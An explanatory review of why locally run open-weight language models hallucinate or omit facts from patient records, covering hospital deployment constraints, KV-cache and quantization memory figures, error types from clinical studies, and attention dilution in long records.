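# Hallucination and uneven attention in locally run open-weight language models used for clinical reasoning

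## Language models run inside a hospital and their two failures

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text and stores what it learns in its parameters, billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. OpenAI and Google keep their main models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Llama (from Meta), Qwen (from Alibaba) and DeepSeek-R1 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the models on their own machines.

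Hospitals use these models on patient records, the electronic files that hold a patient's notes, laboratory results, medications and reports. A doctor might ask which antibiotics a patient has reacted to, or want a one-page summary of ten years of kidney disease before a consultation. Sometimes the model hallucinates, meaning that its answer contains a statement the record contradicts or doesn't support. It can also fail to use a fact that is plainly in the record, because of where the fact appears or because the model internally gives more weight to other text. Missing a fact may cause the hallucination in some cases, but nobody can test this without first distinguishing the two failures.

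### Why hospitals run the models themselves

Hospitals run language models on their own computers mainly to protect patient privacy. A question to a commercial chatbot carries any patient text it contains outside the hospital network, and *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals in many countries therefore forbid external services for clinical data. Researchers face the same constraint. *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models*, a British study, cited UK law when it excluded every model that needs an internet connection. At Lausanne University Hospital, where cloud services were banned for patient data and computing power was limited, *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested only models of 1 to 24 billion parameters.

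The bar on hosted models is not universal. Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on *MedAlign*, a set of clinicians' questions about real Stanford records, through a Microsoft service that complied with US health privacy law. However, the provider's content filter blocked 44 of the 303 questions, probably because medical notes describe anatomy. A hospital that runs its own model chooses its own filters. It also pays no fee per question, and the model stays the same until the hospital replaces it, whereas a vendor can change or withdraw a hosted model without asking. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) lists the lack of fees and the model's stability as advantages alongside privacy.

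Local deployment means running the model on hardware the hospital controls so that no patient data leaves it, but this still takes security work. Nowak and colleagues point out that a faulty software component or a wrong setting can leak data even from a machine inside the hospital, and that chat histories and server logs become new stores of patient information. Their system in Bonn blocks outgoing connections and shuts itself down if a forbidden one becomes possible.

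The larger obstacle for most hospitals is hardware. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes how hospitals are pushed towards local models to protect privacy, and towards small ones because large models need so much memory.

### From a record to the next word

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model handles as single units. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 has a list of about 128,000 possible tokens and that one token covers an average of 3.94 characters in a sample of English text. Medical records need more tokens for the same length of text. The 276 records in MedAlign average about 3.4 characters per token (84 million characters and 24.6 million tokens), though the comparison is rough because they were counted with a different token list. *Evaluating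 Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) converted coded events from MIMIC-IV, a research database of American hospital records, into text and measured a median of 7.41 tokens per event.

The model then represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The operation that does this is attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, around one formula:

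Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stand for queries, keys and values. The model computes all three by multiplying each token's vector with learned matrices. Loosely, a query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this point in the text, a key encodes what kind a token holds, and a value is the information itself. To calculate attention for one token, the model multiplies its query with the key of every available token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per available token, which is high where query and key match. The model divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. It then applies softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The resulting attention weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Finally, the model multiplies each value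 by its weight and adds everything up.

Training depends on dividing the scores by √d. Without this division, keys with many dimensions produce large scores, and softmax then gives nearly all the weight to one token, which leaves almost no training signal.

In this example, the tokens are "potassium", "was", "5.9" and the comma after them, though real systems would probably split 5.9 further. The model is about to write what follows the comma, so it uses the comma's query, which is (2, 2, 0, 0) here, with d = 4.

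| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| potassium | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| was | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | (0, 0) |
| 5.9 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.64 | (0, 1) |
| , | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.24, 0.64). If the first number represented "this is about potassium" and the second "the result is high", the comma's vector would now contain both, the second more strongly. In a real model, the numbers don't have such clear meanings.

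Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head computes its own weights, so every token has 1,024 separate sets of attention weights. Any single description of a model's attention is therefore always based on a selection from these sets or an average over them.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token on its list, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "potassium was 5.9," the token "high" might get a large share of the probability. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. A transformer can draw on all the text before the point it has reached, including a line from the start of the record, because Vaswani and colleagues masked only the tokens that come later. Roustan and Bastardot (2025) therefore make an error in *The Clinicians’ Guide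 to Large Language Models* when they state that each token depends on the previous one and not on the whole sequence. They are right that the procedure is designed to produce a probable continuation and does not check the chosen word against the record.

### Why local models are small, compressed or fed part of the record

Each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Computing them afresh every time would be very slow, so the software keeps them in the memory of the graphics card, in what engineers call the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size per token as

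2 × layers × key/value heads × d × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. *KV-LTM* (2026) works this out for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model that appears in a great many clinical tests: 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 131 kB for every token it reads. The 8 in that product is already an economy. Groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, and without the sharing the figure would be four times as high.

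The median record in *MedAlign* is 63,745 tokens long, according to the paper's table, and the mean is about 89,000. The paper's text gives the median as 78,418, and other papers have repeated that number. The table lists 78,418 as the interquartile range, so the text probably takes its figure from the wrong column. A round figure of 78,000 tokens lies between the median and the mean and is reasonable for an ordinary long record. The longest record in the set is far longer, at 496,148 tokens.

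At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16.1 GB. The record adds 78,000 × 131,072 bytes, or 10.2 GB. The total of 26.3 GB is too large for the better consumer cards, which have 24 GB. With the lower median, the total is 24.4 GB, which leaves almost no memory for intermediate results.

The usual solution is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains the formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. In its simpler formats, the program divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and stores a step size s for each block and, in some formats, a starting value m. It then replaces each parameter with the code q for which s × q + m is closest to the original value. Four bits allow only 16 codes, 0 to 15. If the parameters in a block run from −0.30 to 0.45, 16 evenly spaced values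 lie 0.05 apart. A parameter of 0.12 gets code 8, and the model then calculates with 0.10. Each added bit roughly halves the step and the typical error.

Storing a model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 should save 75% of the space. But the step sizes and starting values also take up space, and some parts of the model stay at higher precision, so Kurt measured a saving of 69% for Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. This shrinks Llama-3.1-8B to 4.9 GB and lowers its average score on Kurt's five general benchmarks by a third of a point.

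| Llama-3.1-8B with one record of 78,000 tokens | Parameters | Keys and values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at 16 bits | 16.1 GB | 10.2 GB | 26.3 GB |
| Parameters at 4 bits | 4.9 GB | 10.2 GB | 15.1 GB |
| Parameters at 4 bits, keys and values at 8 | 4.9 GB | 5.1 GB | 10.0 GB |

The model and the record now fit in memory, but these formats compress only the parameters, and the record now takes up more memory than they do. Two doctors who ask about different patients at the same time need two caches, which brings the total back above 25 GB. Other methods can compress the keys and values too, to between 8 and 2 bits. Singh notes that a few very large entries in the keys cause most of the error, and that quality falls faster below 4 bits unless the method handles those entries separately.

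Larger models need more memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 140 GB at 16 bits, and its cache for the same record would alone exceed the capacity of a 24 GB card. Nowak and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on eight 80 GB cards. Even at one byte per parameter, the model would have needed 671 GB, more than the cards' combined 640 GB, so they compressed it. A Belgian university hospital spent $400,000 on a server for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, still limited the hospital's own notes to 20 documents and 50,000 characters per question.

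Newer designs need somewhat less memory for the cache. In Qwen3.6-27B only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, and *Minima-KV* (2026) puts its cache at 65,536 bytes per token, half that of the much smaller Llama. If 4-bit storage shrinks the cache in the same proportion, the model and a 78,000-token record come to about 22 GB, which just fits in memory for one user at a time.

Memory can also run out outside the cache. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, cut every record to 16,384 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, although the model accepts 128,000, because inputs of 32,000 tokens or more exceeded the memory of an 80 GB card. The step that computes the scores for the next token used up the memory, while the cache takes less than 2 GB at 32,000 tokens. A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in, is therefore a poor guide to how much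 of a record it received in a given hospital or study. Readers need the input length actually used to interpret a published error rate.

### Hallucination and omission

Here is an invented record, much shorter than any real one.

> 3 May 2021. Face swelled after amoxicillin. Penicillin allergy.
>
> 14 June 2022. Annual review. Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily for blood pressure.
>
> 9 January 2024. Potassium was 5.9, so stopped lisinopril and started amlodipine 5 mg.
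>
> 20 August 2025. Fever and cough. Chest X-ray shows pneumonia.

A doctor asks the model for the patient's current medication and allergies. If the answer lists lisinopril, that is a hallucination because it contradicts the January 2024 entry. A daily aspirin in the answer would also be a hallucination, because nothing in the record supports it, even though nothing contradicts it. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) draws the same distinction for summaries of hospital stays and gives a real example of an unsupported statement, in which Qwen2.5 wrote that a patient was 45 years old when the source gave no age. A hallucination can also contradict medical fact rather than the record, such as a claim that amoxicillin is safe for someone with a penicillin allergy. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) uses the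 term more broadly, to include faulty reasoning and unsuitable treatment plans.

An answer that includes amlodipine but leaves out penicillin contains no false statement, but it is dangerous because the patient has pneumonia and someone is about to choose an antibiotic. This error is an omission, meaning that the answer leaves out a clinically relevant fact that is in the record. A vague answer can also be an omission. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts one when the source has "ceftriaxone 1 g q24h" (one gram every 24 hours) and the model reports only that the patient got an antibiotic. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* classifies missing details as hallucinations, which makes studies harder to compare. False statements and omissions need to be counted separately because a remedy may well reduce one while increasing the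 other. For example, a model that reports less will make fewer false statements but omit more facts.

The line between hallucination and fair inference is harder to draw. Suppose the model writes that lisinopril probably raised the patient's potassium. The record never says so, but most doctors would infer it because the drug is known to raise potassium. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) accepts a claim if the source states it, if it paraphrases the source in medical terms, or if a trained clinician would reasonably infer it. It always counts a drug, dose, frequency or duration as a hallucination if the source has no equivalent, and does the same for a diagnosis that the symptoms don't suggest. This standard seems about right for clinical use, but graders have to decide which inferences are reasonable, so a stricter grader will report a higher hallucination rate for the same answers.

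A missed fact can lead to either an omission or a hallucination. If the model overlooks the 2021 entry, its answer has an omission if it doesn't mention allergies and a hallucination if it says "no known allergies". In a real example from Fleming and colleagues, a clinician asked whether a patient had ever taken a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Three clinicians who read the record answered yes and named the drugs. MPT-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, answered that she had never taken one. But the model could read only 2,048 tokens, around 3% of a typical record in that set, so the statins may never have been in its input. The answer is a hallucination when checked against the record, but could be a bad guess from missing evidence when checked against the text the model received. Studies differ in which of the two they check against.

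### Two things that go by the name of uneven attention

People who say that a model "pays attention unevenly" can mean something inside the model or something in its answers.

From here on, "uneven attention" means only that a model's attention weights fall mainly on uninformative text while the evidence gets little. In the four-token example, if the keys stay the same and the comma's query changes to (0, 2, 0, 8), the scaled scores become 1, 0, 1 and 4. The comma now gives 0.89 of its weight to itself and only 0.04 to the potassium result. The weighted sum shrinks to (0.04, 0.04), so almost no information about the high potassium gets through. The same thing would happen in the invented record if, when the model was about to write the patient's allergies, its heads put most of their weight on dates and full stops and hardly any on the entry of May 2021. Researchers can read the attention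 weights directly from an open-weight model because they have all its parameters.

Whether an attention weight is small depends on the length of the text. Suppose the token with the evidence has a scaled score of 3 and every other token scores 0. The evidence token's weight is 0.87 among four tokens but 0.00026 among 78,000, even though the query and key match equally well in both cases. In the longer text, it would need a score of about 13 to reach 0.87. This example doesn't prove that models must fail on long records, because real scores are never that uniform and trained heads do produce sharp peaks. But a raw weight from a long record is hard to interpret without comparing it with the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly, which is 0.000013 for 78,000 tokens.

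Position bias is a change in a model's accuracy caused only by where the needed fact appears in the input. A tester can check for it by placing an allergy entry at the start, middle, and end of a long record in turn, keeping the wording the same, and asking the same question each time. If the model names the allergy in the first and last versions but misses it in the middle one, it has a position bias. The test doesn't require looking at attention weights. Basu used real records and compared accuracy across questions grouped by where the answer already appeared in the patient's history. Because he didn't move the same fact around, differences between the questions also affect his results. He attributes the pattern to how softmax attention treats the middle of a long text, but he measured the accuracy of answers, not attention.

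Either failure can occur without the other. The allergy entry may get almost no attention weight when the model answers, and the answer may still be right because a later letter repeats the allergy, or because an earlier layer has already copied the information into the vector of another token that does get weight. Conversely, an attention head can put most of its weight on the January 2024 entry, including "stopped lisinopril", and the model can still write that the patient takes lisinopril.

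## Why models misstate patient records

A model can give most of its attention to the right entry in a record and still misreport it, so these errors must have other causes too. Research on medical models suggests four possible causes: training that rewards likely text, gaps in medical knowledge, failure to combine facts from different notes, and confusion over dates or how certain a diagnosis was. These overlap considerably, and several can contribute to a single wrong answer.

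### Training rewards likely text

A language model learns by predicting text that people have already written. At each position, the training program calculates a loss, −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. Suppose a training text contains "stopped lisinopril and started amlodipine". The loss at "amlodipine" is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if the model gave it 0.05. The program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

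The training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is the same whether the other 0.5 goes to a drug that would harm the patient or to a harmless alternative spelling. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) traces hallucination to this objective, saying that it favours likely wording over accuracy and makes models overconfident.

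That is probably right but incomplete, because the same training objective also teaches a model to use the text it is given. A discharge letter usually repeats drugs from earlier in the record, so a model that looks them up will predict the letter better than one that guesses common drugs. The risk of error is greatest when a patient is unusual, because what the model learned from millions of other texts then conflicts with the record.

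*Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures*, an article on a health management news site, reports that models blamed enalapril for a cough that testers had described as starting before the patient's first dose. Enalapril, a blood-pressure drug from the same family as lisinopril, is well known for causing a cough. Some models recommended stopping it, which could have left the patient without a needed drug and with the real cause of the cough untreated. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025) states more generally that models trained to predict the next token often struggle to tell correlation from causation or to quantify clinical uncertainty.

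When a model writes what is usually true of similar patients instead of using the record, it gets a typical patient right and nobody notices. Gonehal, Wen and Novey point out in *The Hallucination Dependence Index* that two models can each have 87% of their claims supported by the evidence even though only one of them uses it. Their index compares a model's output with and without the evidence, using otherwise identical prompts, and gives the share of hallucinations that the evidence removes. A model that makes 40 unsupported claims without the evidence and 10 with it would score 0.75, while one that goes from 12 to 10 would score only 0.17, although both make the same number of unsupported claims when given the evidence.

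### Missing medical knowledge

Some answers depend on facts that the record doesn't contain. The invented record lists a penicillin allergy, but a model asked whether the patient can take co-amoxiclav also needs the fact that this drug contains a penicillin.

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, looked for gaps of this kind in DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter model. It correctly answered 93 of 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. A clinician then read the reasoning behind the seven errors. One was a factual mistake about the maximum speed of hexokinase, an enzyme that processes glucose. In another, the model gave too much weight to a baby's age as a reason not to use a drug that closes a blood vessel near the heart, and so chose surgery.

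Other errors had little to do with knowledge. The model recognised a blocked leg artery, explained why it was urgent and chose surgery, but skipped the blood thinner that has to come first. In a newborn vomiting bile, it quickly settled on a classic diagnosis and gave too little weight to findings that didn't fit, an error doctors call anchoring. By a generous count, knowledge gaps explain three or four of the seven errors. The share is probably larger in the 7- or 8-billion-parameter models that many hospitals run, because they have much less room to store facts.

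### Whether medical training reduces hallucination

Models fine-tuned on medical text, meaning trained further on it after their initial training, can hallucinate more often than general models, even though fine-tuning is the obvious remedy for missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, while medical models such as Google's open-weight MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

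This gap is unlikely to be chance. Seven models against four make 28 pairings, and the reported test statistic of 27 means that the general model did better in all but one. If the two groups were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time, which matches the paper's p-value of 0.012. (The paper also gives an effect size of −0.64. A count of 27 out of 28 would make it −0.93, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

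Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the broad knowledge and reasoning ability models gain in their initial general training, not from narrow optimisation. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) builds on this result to suggest that narrow tuning can erode a model's factual knowledge. But the general and medical models differ in more than medical training. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large commercial system, while MedGemma has at most 27 billion parameters. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) names PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B among the models that Kim and colleagues studied, and lists them at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both date from April 2023. A 25-point gap between such models and Gemini could come from size and age alone.

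Ogundoyin and colleagues' own comparison has the same weakness. Custom medical chatbots on OpenAI's store scored 0.924 out of 1 for factual accuracy, while the best of ten open-weight medical models, Galactica, scored 0.648. Galactica has 120 billion parameters but dates from 2022. The other nine have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none is newer than September 2024.

A fairer test compares each medical model with the general model it was built from. Dada, Koraş and colleagues did this for 12 medical models on six clinical tasks in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, and 11 did worse than their base models. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) used questions that were probably not in the medical models' fine-tuning data. On cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, OpenBioLLM-8B answered 30% correctly and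 Llama-3-8B answered 64.3% correctly. The 70-billion-parameter versions performed about equally on cases from JAMA.

These results support Kim and colleagues, but they count correct answers, not hallucinations. The evidence closest to the original question goes against them. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma's developers had three physicians rate each answer to a set of open-ended medical questions. The physicians rated 15.4% of answers from MedGemma 4B as inaccurate, compared with 18.5% from Gemma 3 4B, the general model of the same size. The difference is small, and the developers warn that raters vary, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that medical training in itself makes a model hallucinate.

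How developers carry out the training seems to matter more. Fine-tuning changes the parameters to lower the loss on the new texts, and nothing in that process protects abilities those texts don't exercise. When a model loses such abilities, engineers call it catastrophic forgetting. BioMistral-7B, a 2024 model made by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical research papers, shows what this can look like. In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked it to find the mistake in one of its own answers, and it often produced unrelated biomedical text.

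*MedVH* tested models that read medical images as well as text, and found that those fine-tuned on small medical datasets hallucinated more than general models, even though they did better on standard medical tasks. A high licensing exam score is therefore weak evidence that a medical model will report patient records accurately. A hospital considering such a model should use questions about patient records to compare it with its base model.

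### Combining facts from several notes

Liao and colleagues also collected BioMistral's mistakes on real records. They used 962 questions from EHRNoteQA, a test set about discharge summaries (letters written at the end of a hospital stay) in MIMIC-IV. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each of BioMistral's free-text answers with a reference answer that clinicians had checked, and marked 614 (63.8%) correct and 348 wrong.

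Accuracy fell from 74.1% when the question came with one discharge summary to 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has difficulty combining information from longer and more complex records.

A simpler explanation is that the notes did not fit in the model's context window. BioMistral's window is about 4,000 tokens, and Liao and colleagues say that long discharge notes can use up most of it. Three notes would have about 1,300 tokens each, and fewer once the question and answer are included. At 3.4 characters per token, the average in the MedAlign records, 1,300 tokens is about 4,500 characters or 700 words. Facts beyond that limit never reach the model, as may have happened with MPT-7B and the statins, and the result looks the same as a failure to combine facts.

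Accuracy may also fall with more notes because the model has to get more facts right. Suppose a question needs one fact from each note, and the model gets each fact right 74.1% of the time, independently of the others. It would answer 0.741² or 55% of two-note questions correctly, and 0.741³ or 41% of three-note questions. The measured figures, 62.3% and 38.9%, are fairly close. This calculation is only a rough guide, since many questions surely need fewer facts, but accuracy can fall this steeply even if the model has no special difficulty combining facts. More notes also put more facts in the middle of the input, where position bias could contribute to errors.

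A tester would have to do two things to tell these explanations apart, which are to count only the questions whose notes fit entirely in the context window, and to add irrelevant notes to one-note questions to see whether length alone lowers accuracy. In a separate comparison by Liao and colleagues, after correction for the judge's errors, BioMistral scored 48.1% on the 962 questions, Llama-3.1-8B 92.1%, Qwen2.5-7B 91.6% and Qwen3-8B 96.3%. Models of about the same size as BioMistral can therefore answer nearly all of these questions. But they are also newer, have much longer windows and had no special medical training, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains their higher scores.

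One of BioMistral's errors does look like a failure to combine facts. The question was whether a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had improved between two dates nine months apart. BioMistral answered that the level "did not improve from 9.0 g/dL" on the first date to 11.6 on the second. Both numbers and dates are correct, so the short window can't have caused the error. The model may not have connected a higher number with improvement. Word order may also have contributed, because BioMistral wrote "No" before the two values, and a sentence that starts with "No" is likely to continue with a denial.

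The hip-fracture case is harder to interpret. BioMistral was asked what had caused a stress fracture near the top of the patient's thighbone and how doctors had treated it. Its answer gave a fall from standing height as the cause and an operation to insert a metal nail as the treatment. The reference answer gives a drug, "phosphomax", as the cause and a total hip replacement as the treatment. "Phosphomax" is almost certainly a misspelling of Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug that can in rare cases cause this kind of fracture.

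All of the causes discussed so far could have contributed, but the answer alone isn't enough to tell which did. Falls break far more hips than drugs do, and nailing is a usual treatment for a fracture at this site, so BioMistral gave the likely answer to both halves of the question. The right answer required linking a misspelled drug name to a rare side effect. The relevant passage may also have fallen outside the window.

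### What kinds of errors the models make

Liao and colleagues sort errors into six types and give an example of each.

| Error type | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Which drugs at discharge? | Metoprolol and lisinopril | Also warfarin and atorvastatin |
| Fabrication | How did doctors treat the fracture? | Nailing | Total hip replacement |
| Reasoning failure | What was the final diagnosis? | Pneumonia, the first suspicion | Congestive heart failure |
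| Lack of specificity | What was the potassium level? | Low | 3.1 mEq/L |
| Context confusion | Which procedure in the second admission? | Bypass surgery, from the first admission | Valve replacement |
| Temporal error | Antibiotics before or after the culture results? | After | Two days before |

Missing drugs and vague values count as omissions here, and the other four types are hallucinations. Omissions can be just as dangerous, as with the missing warfarin. A doctor who doesn't know the patient takes this blood thinner might prescribe something that causes severe bleeding.

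GPT-4o counted the errors under three broader labels and could give an answer more than one. It marked 341 of the 348 wrong answers (98.0%) as factual errors, 286 (82.2%) as incomplete reasoning and 18 (5.2%) as having fabricated sources. Liao and colleagues infer that BioMistral rarely invents facts and mostly fails to put the evidence together.

The labels are too imprecise to support this. The two common labels were applied 341 and 286 times across 348 wrong answers, so at least 279 answers must have both. "Factual error" can also mean either an invented operation or a misread number. In the hip-fracture case, human reviewers marked both the fall and the nailing as fabricated, but GPT-4o's comment on the same answer discusses the spelling of the drug and how doctors typically treat such fractures, without mentioning fabrication. The true share of invented facts is therefore probably well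 above 5.2%.

### Old entries and unconfirmed diagnoses

In the examples of reasoning failure and context confusion, the model's answer was true or reasonable at an earlier point in the patient's history. If doctors first suspect pneumonia, the word may appear in the admission note, the X-ray request and the antibiotic orders, and those entries remain after the doctors diagnose heart failure. The correct diagnosis may appear only once, in the final letter. A model that picks the diagnosis mentioned most often will then be wrong, even though its answer appears in the record.

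Dates cause similar trouble because the model again has to combine facts, and here the facts conflict. In the invented record, "takes lisinopril 10 mg daily" was accurate in June 2022. To answer a question about current medication, the model has to find that entry and the one from January 2024, work out which is later, and treat it as cancelling the other.

Physicians who examined the hallucinations that remained in Kim and colleagues' tests attributed 64 to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. This fits the DeepSeek-R1 results, where the model often had the facts but weighed them badly. However, the physicians could judge only from what the models had written, so the figures describe the kind of mistake more reliably than its cause. If a model attributes a cough to enalapril when the cough began before treatment, a reader will naturally call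 it a temporal error, but the cause may be that "enalapril" and "cough" appear together so often in the training text. The figures also come from a mix of tasks and models that may not resemble a hospital's own system.

In a survey of 70 clinicians by Kim and colleagues, 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations from AI models and 84.7% thought these could harm patients.

### Whether written reasoning helps

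If faulty reasoning causes most of the remaining errors, making the model reason step by step should help. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before its answer, so the answer can draw on the intermediate steps. For the haemoglobin question, it would write down 9.0 and 11.6 and compare them before answering "yes" or "no". Kim and colleagues found that this significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.6% to more than 97%.

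*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, by contrast, reports that 82 of 95 models (86.3%) scored lower with a chain of thought than without one on 87 tasks built from real clinical text. The models ranged from 1 to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points and GPT-4o lost 3.5. Weaker models lost more, and the 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points.

The two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted hallucinations on tasks that included a lot of medical reasoning. Many of the clinical text tasks require the model to extract or classify information, such as every drug in a note with its dose. Scores on these tasks also drop when the answer is incomplete or worded differently from the reference. Extraction needs little reasoning, and every extra sentence the model writes is another chance to add something that isn't in the note.

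The details support this reading. In a comparison of the same questions with and without a chain of thought, the loss grew with the length of the reasoning, from about 5% to 22% for MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model. The loss was smaller when the reasoning kept to the medical concepts in the input. Answers were more often wrong when the model had added its own numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations to the reasoning, which is worrying for records full of test results. Moëll and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-R1 made more errors when its reasoning was longer, and that its answers were usually right when the reasoning was under 5,000 characters. But they counted only seven errors in total, and the longer reasoning may simply reflect harder questions.

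A chain of thought is therefore unreliable in small local models. Liao and colleagues told five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to first copy out the evidence from the discharge summary, then answer only from that. In theory, this should prevent both invention and drift. It sometimes helped some models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but it didn't reduce errors consistently.

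## How a fact's place in a long record affects whether it is used

A model reading a long record divides its attention among tens of thousands of tokens. It could miss an entry because of the amount of other text or because of where the entry appears. Many tests change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a miss.

### Dilution

A token loses attention weight as the text gets longer, an effect researchers call dilution. A token that scores 5 while all the others score 0 gets 12.9% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 0.19% among 78,000.

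To keep its 12.9% in the longer text, the token would need a score of 9.4. The lead it needs over other tokens grows with the logarithm of the text's length (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025), so a text 78 times as long requires only 4.4 more, the natural logarithm of 78. Models can learn to produce larger leads, and developers can also build in the correction. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one such method, SSMax, which multiplies every score by the logarithm of the text length and a tuned constant. If the constant is set so that scores don't change at 1,000 tokens, a lead of 5 becomes 8.2 at 78,000 tokens, and the token's weight is 4.3% instead of 0.19%.

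The harder problem is that irrelevant tokens don't all score 0. Suppose an attention head scores the right entry 15 and every other token 0. Among 78,000 tokens, the entry then gets 97.7% of the weight, so length hardly matters. But if one other token also scores 15, the right entry's share drops to 49.4%.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five open-weight models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

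Competing codes caused almost all of the drop in accuracy. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97 to 100% of the time when no other sentence gave a code for the river, and 25 to 52% of the time when at least one did. The attention weight on the correct sentence, measured in eight attention heads per model, fell from 51–77% in a short text to 17–31% when competing sentences were present.

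Part of this collapse comes from the test itself. If the river's code is 4821 in one sentence and 7350 in another, nothing in the text shows which one Liu counts as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. At 32,000 tokens, there were about 50 rival codes. The result for neutral text doesn't have this weakness, and it is good evidence that length alone doesn't make a small model lose a simple fact. Length may still harm other tasks. Padding exam questions with 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%.

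Patient records are closer to Liu's competing sentences than to random words. A patient with kidney disease may have forty potassium results in nearly identical wording. Unlike the river's codes, these include a right answer, but the model can find the result the doctor wants only by its date.

### Copying heads and attention sinks

Language models seem to rely mostly on a few attention heads to retrieve a fact from a long text. To find these heads, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked about it. They counted a head as copying a token when the token it weighted most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model was writing. A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token answer scored 0.9.

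In every model tested from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral families, only about 3 to 6% of attention heads scored above 0.1. Further training barely changed which heads these were. In a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long texts, 12 heads copied in every test, while others copied only for certain words or contexts.

When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 strongest copying heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the hidden-sentence test. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less harm. The errors also changed as the researchers switched off more copying heads. At first the models omitted part of the answer, for example mentioning a sandwich but not the park where one should eat it. Later they hallucinated, writing fluent sentences with an invented answer.

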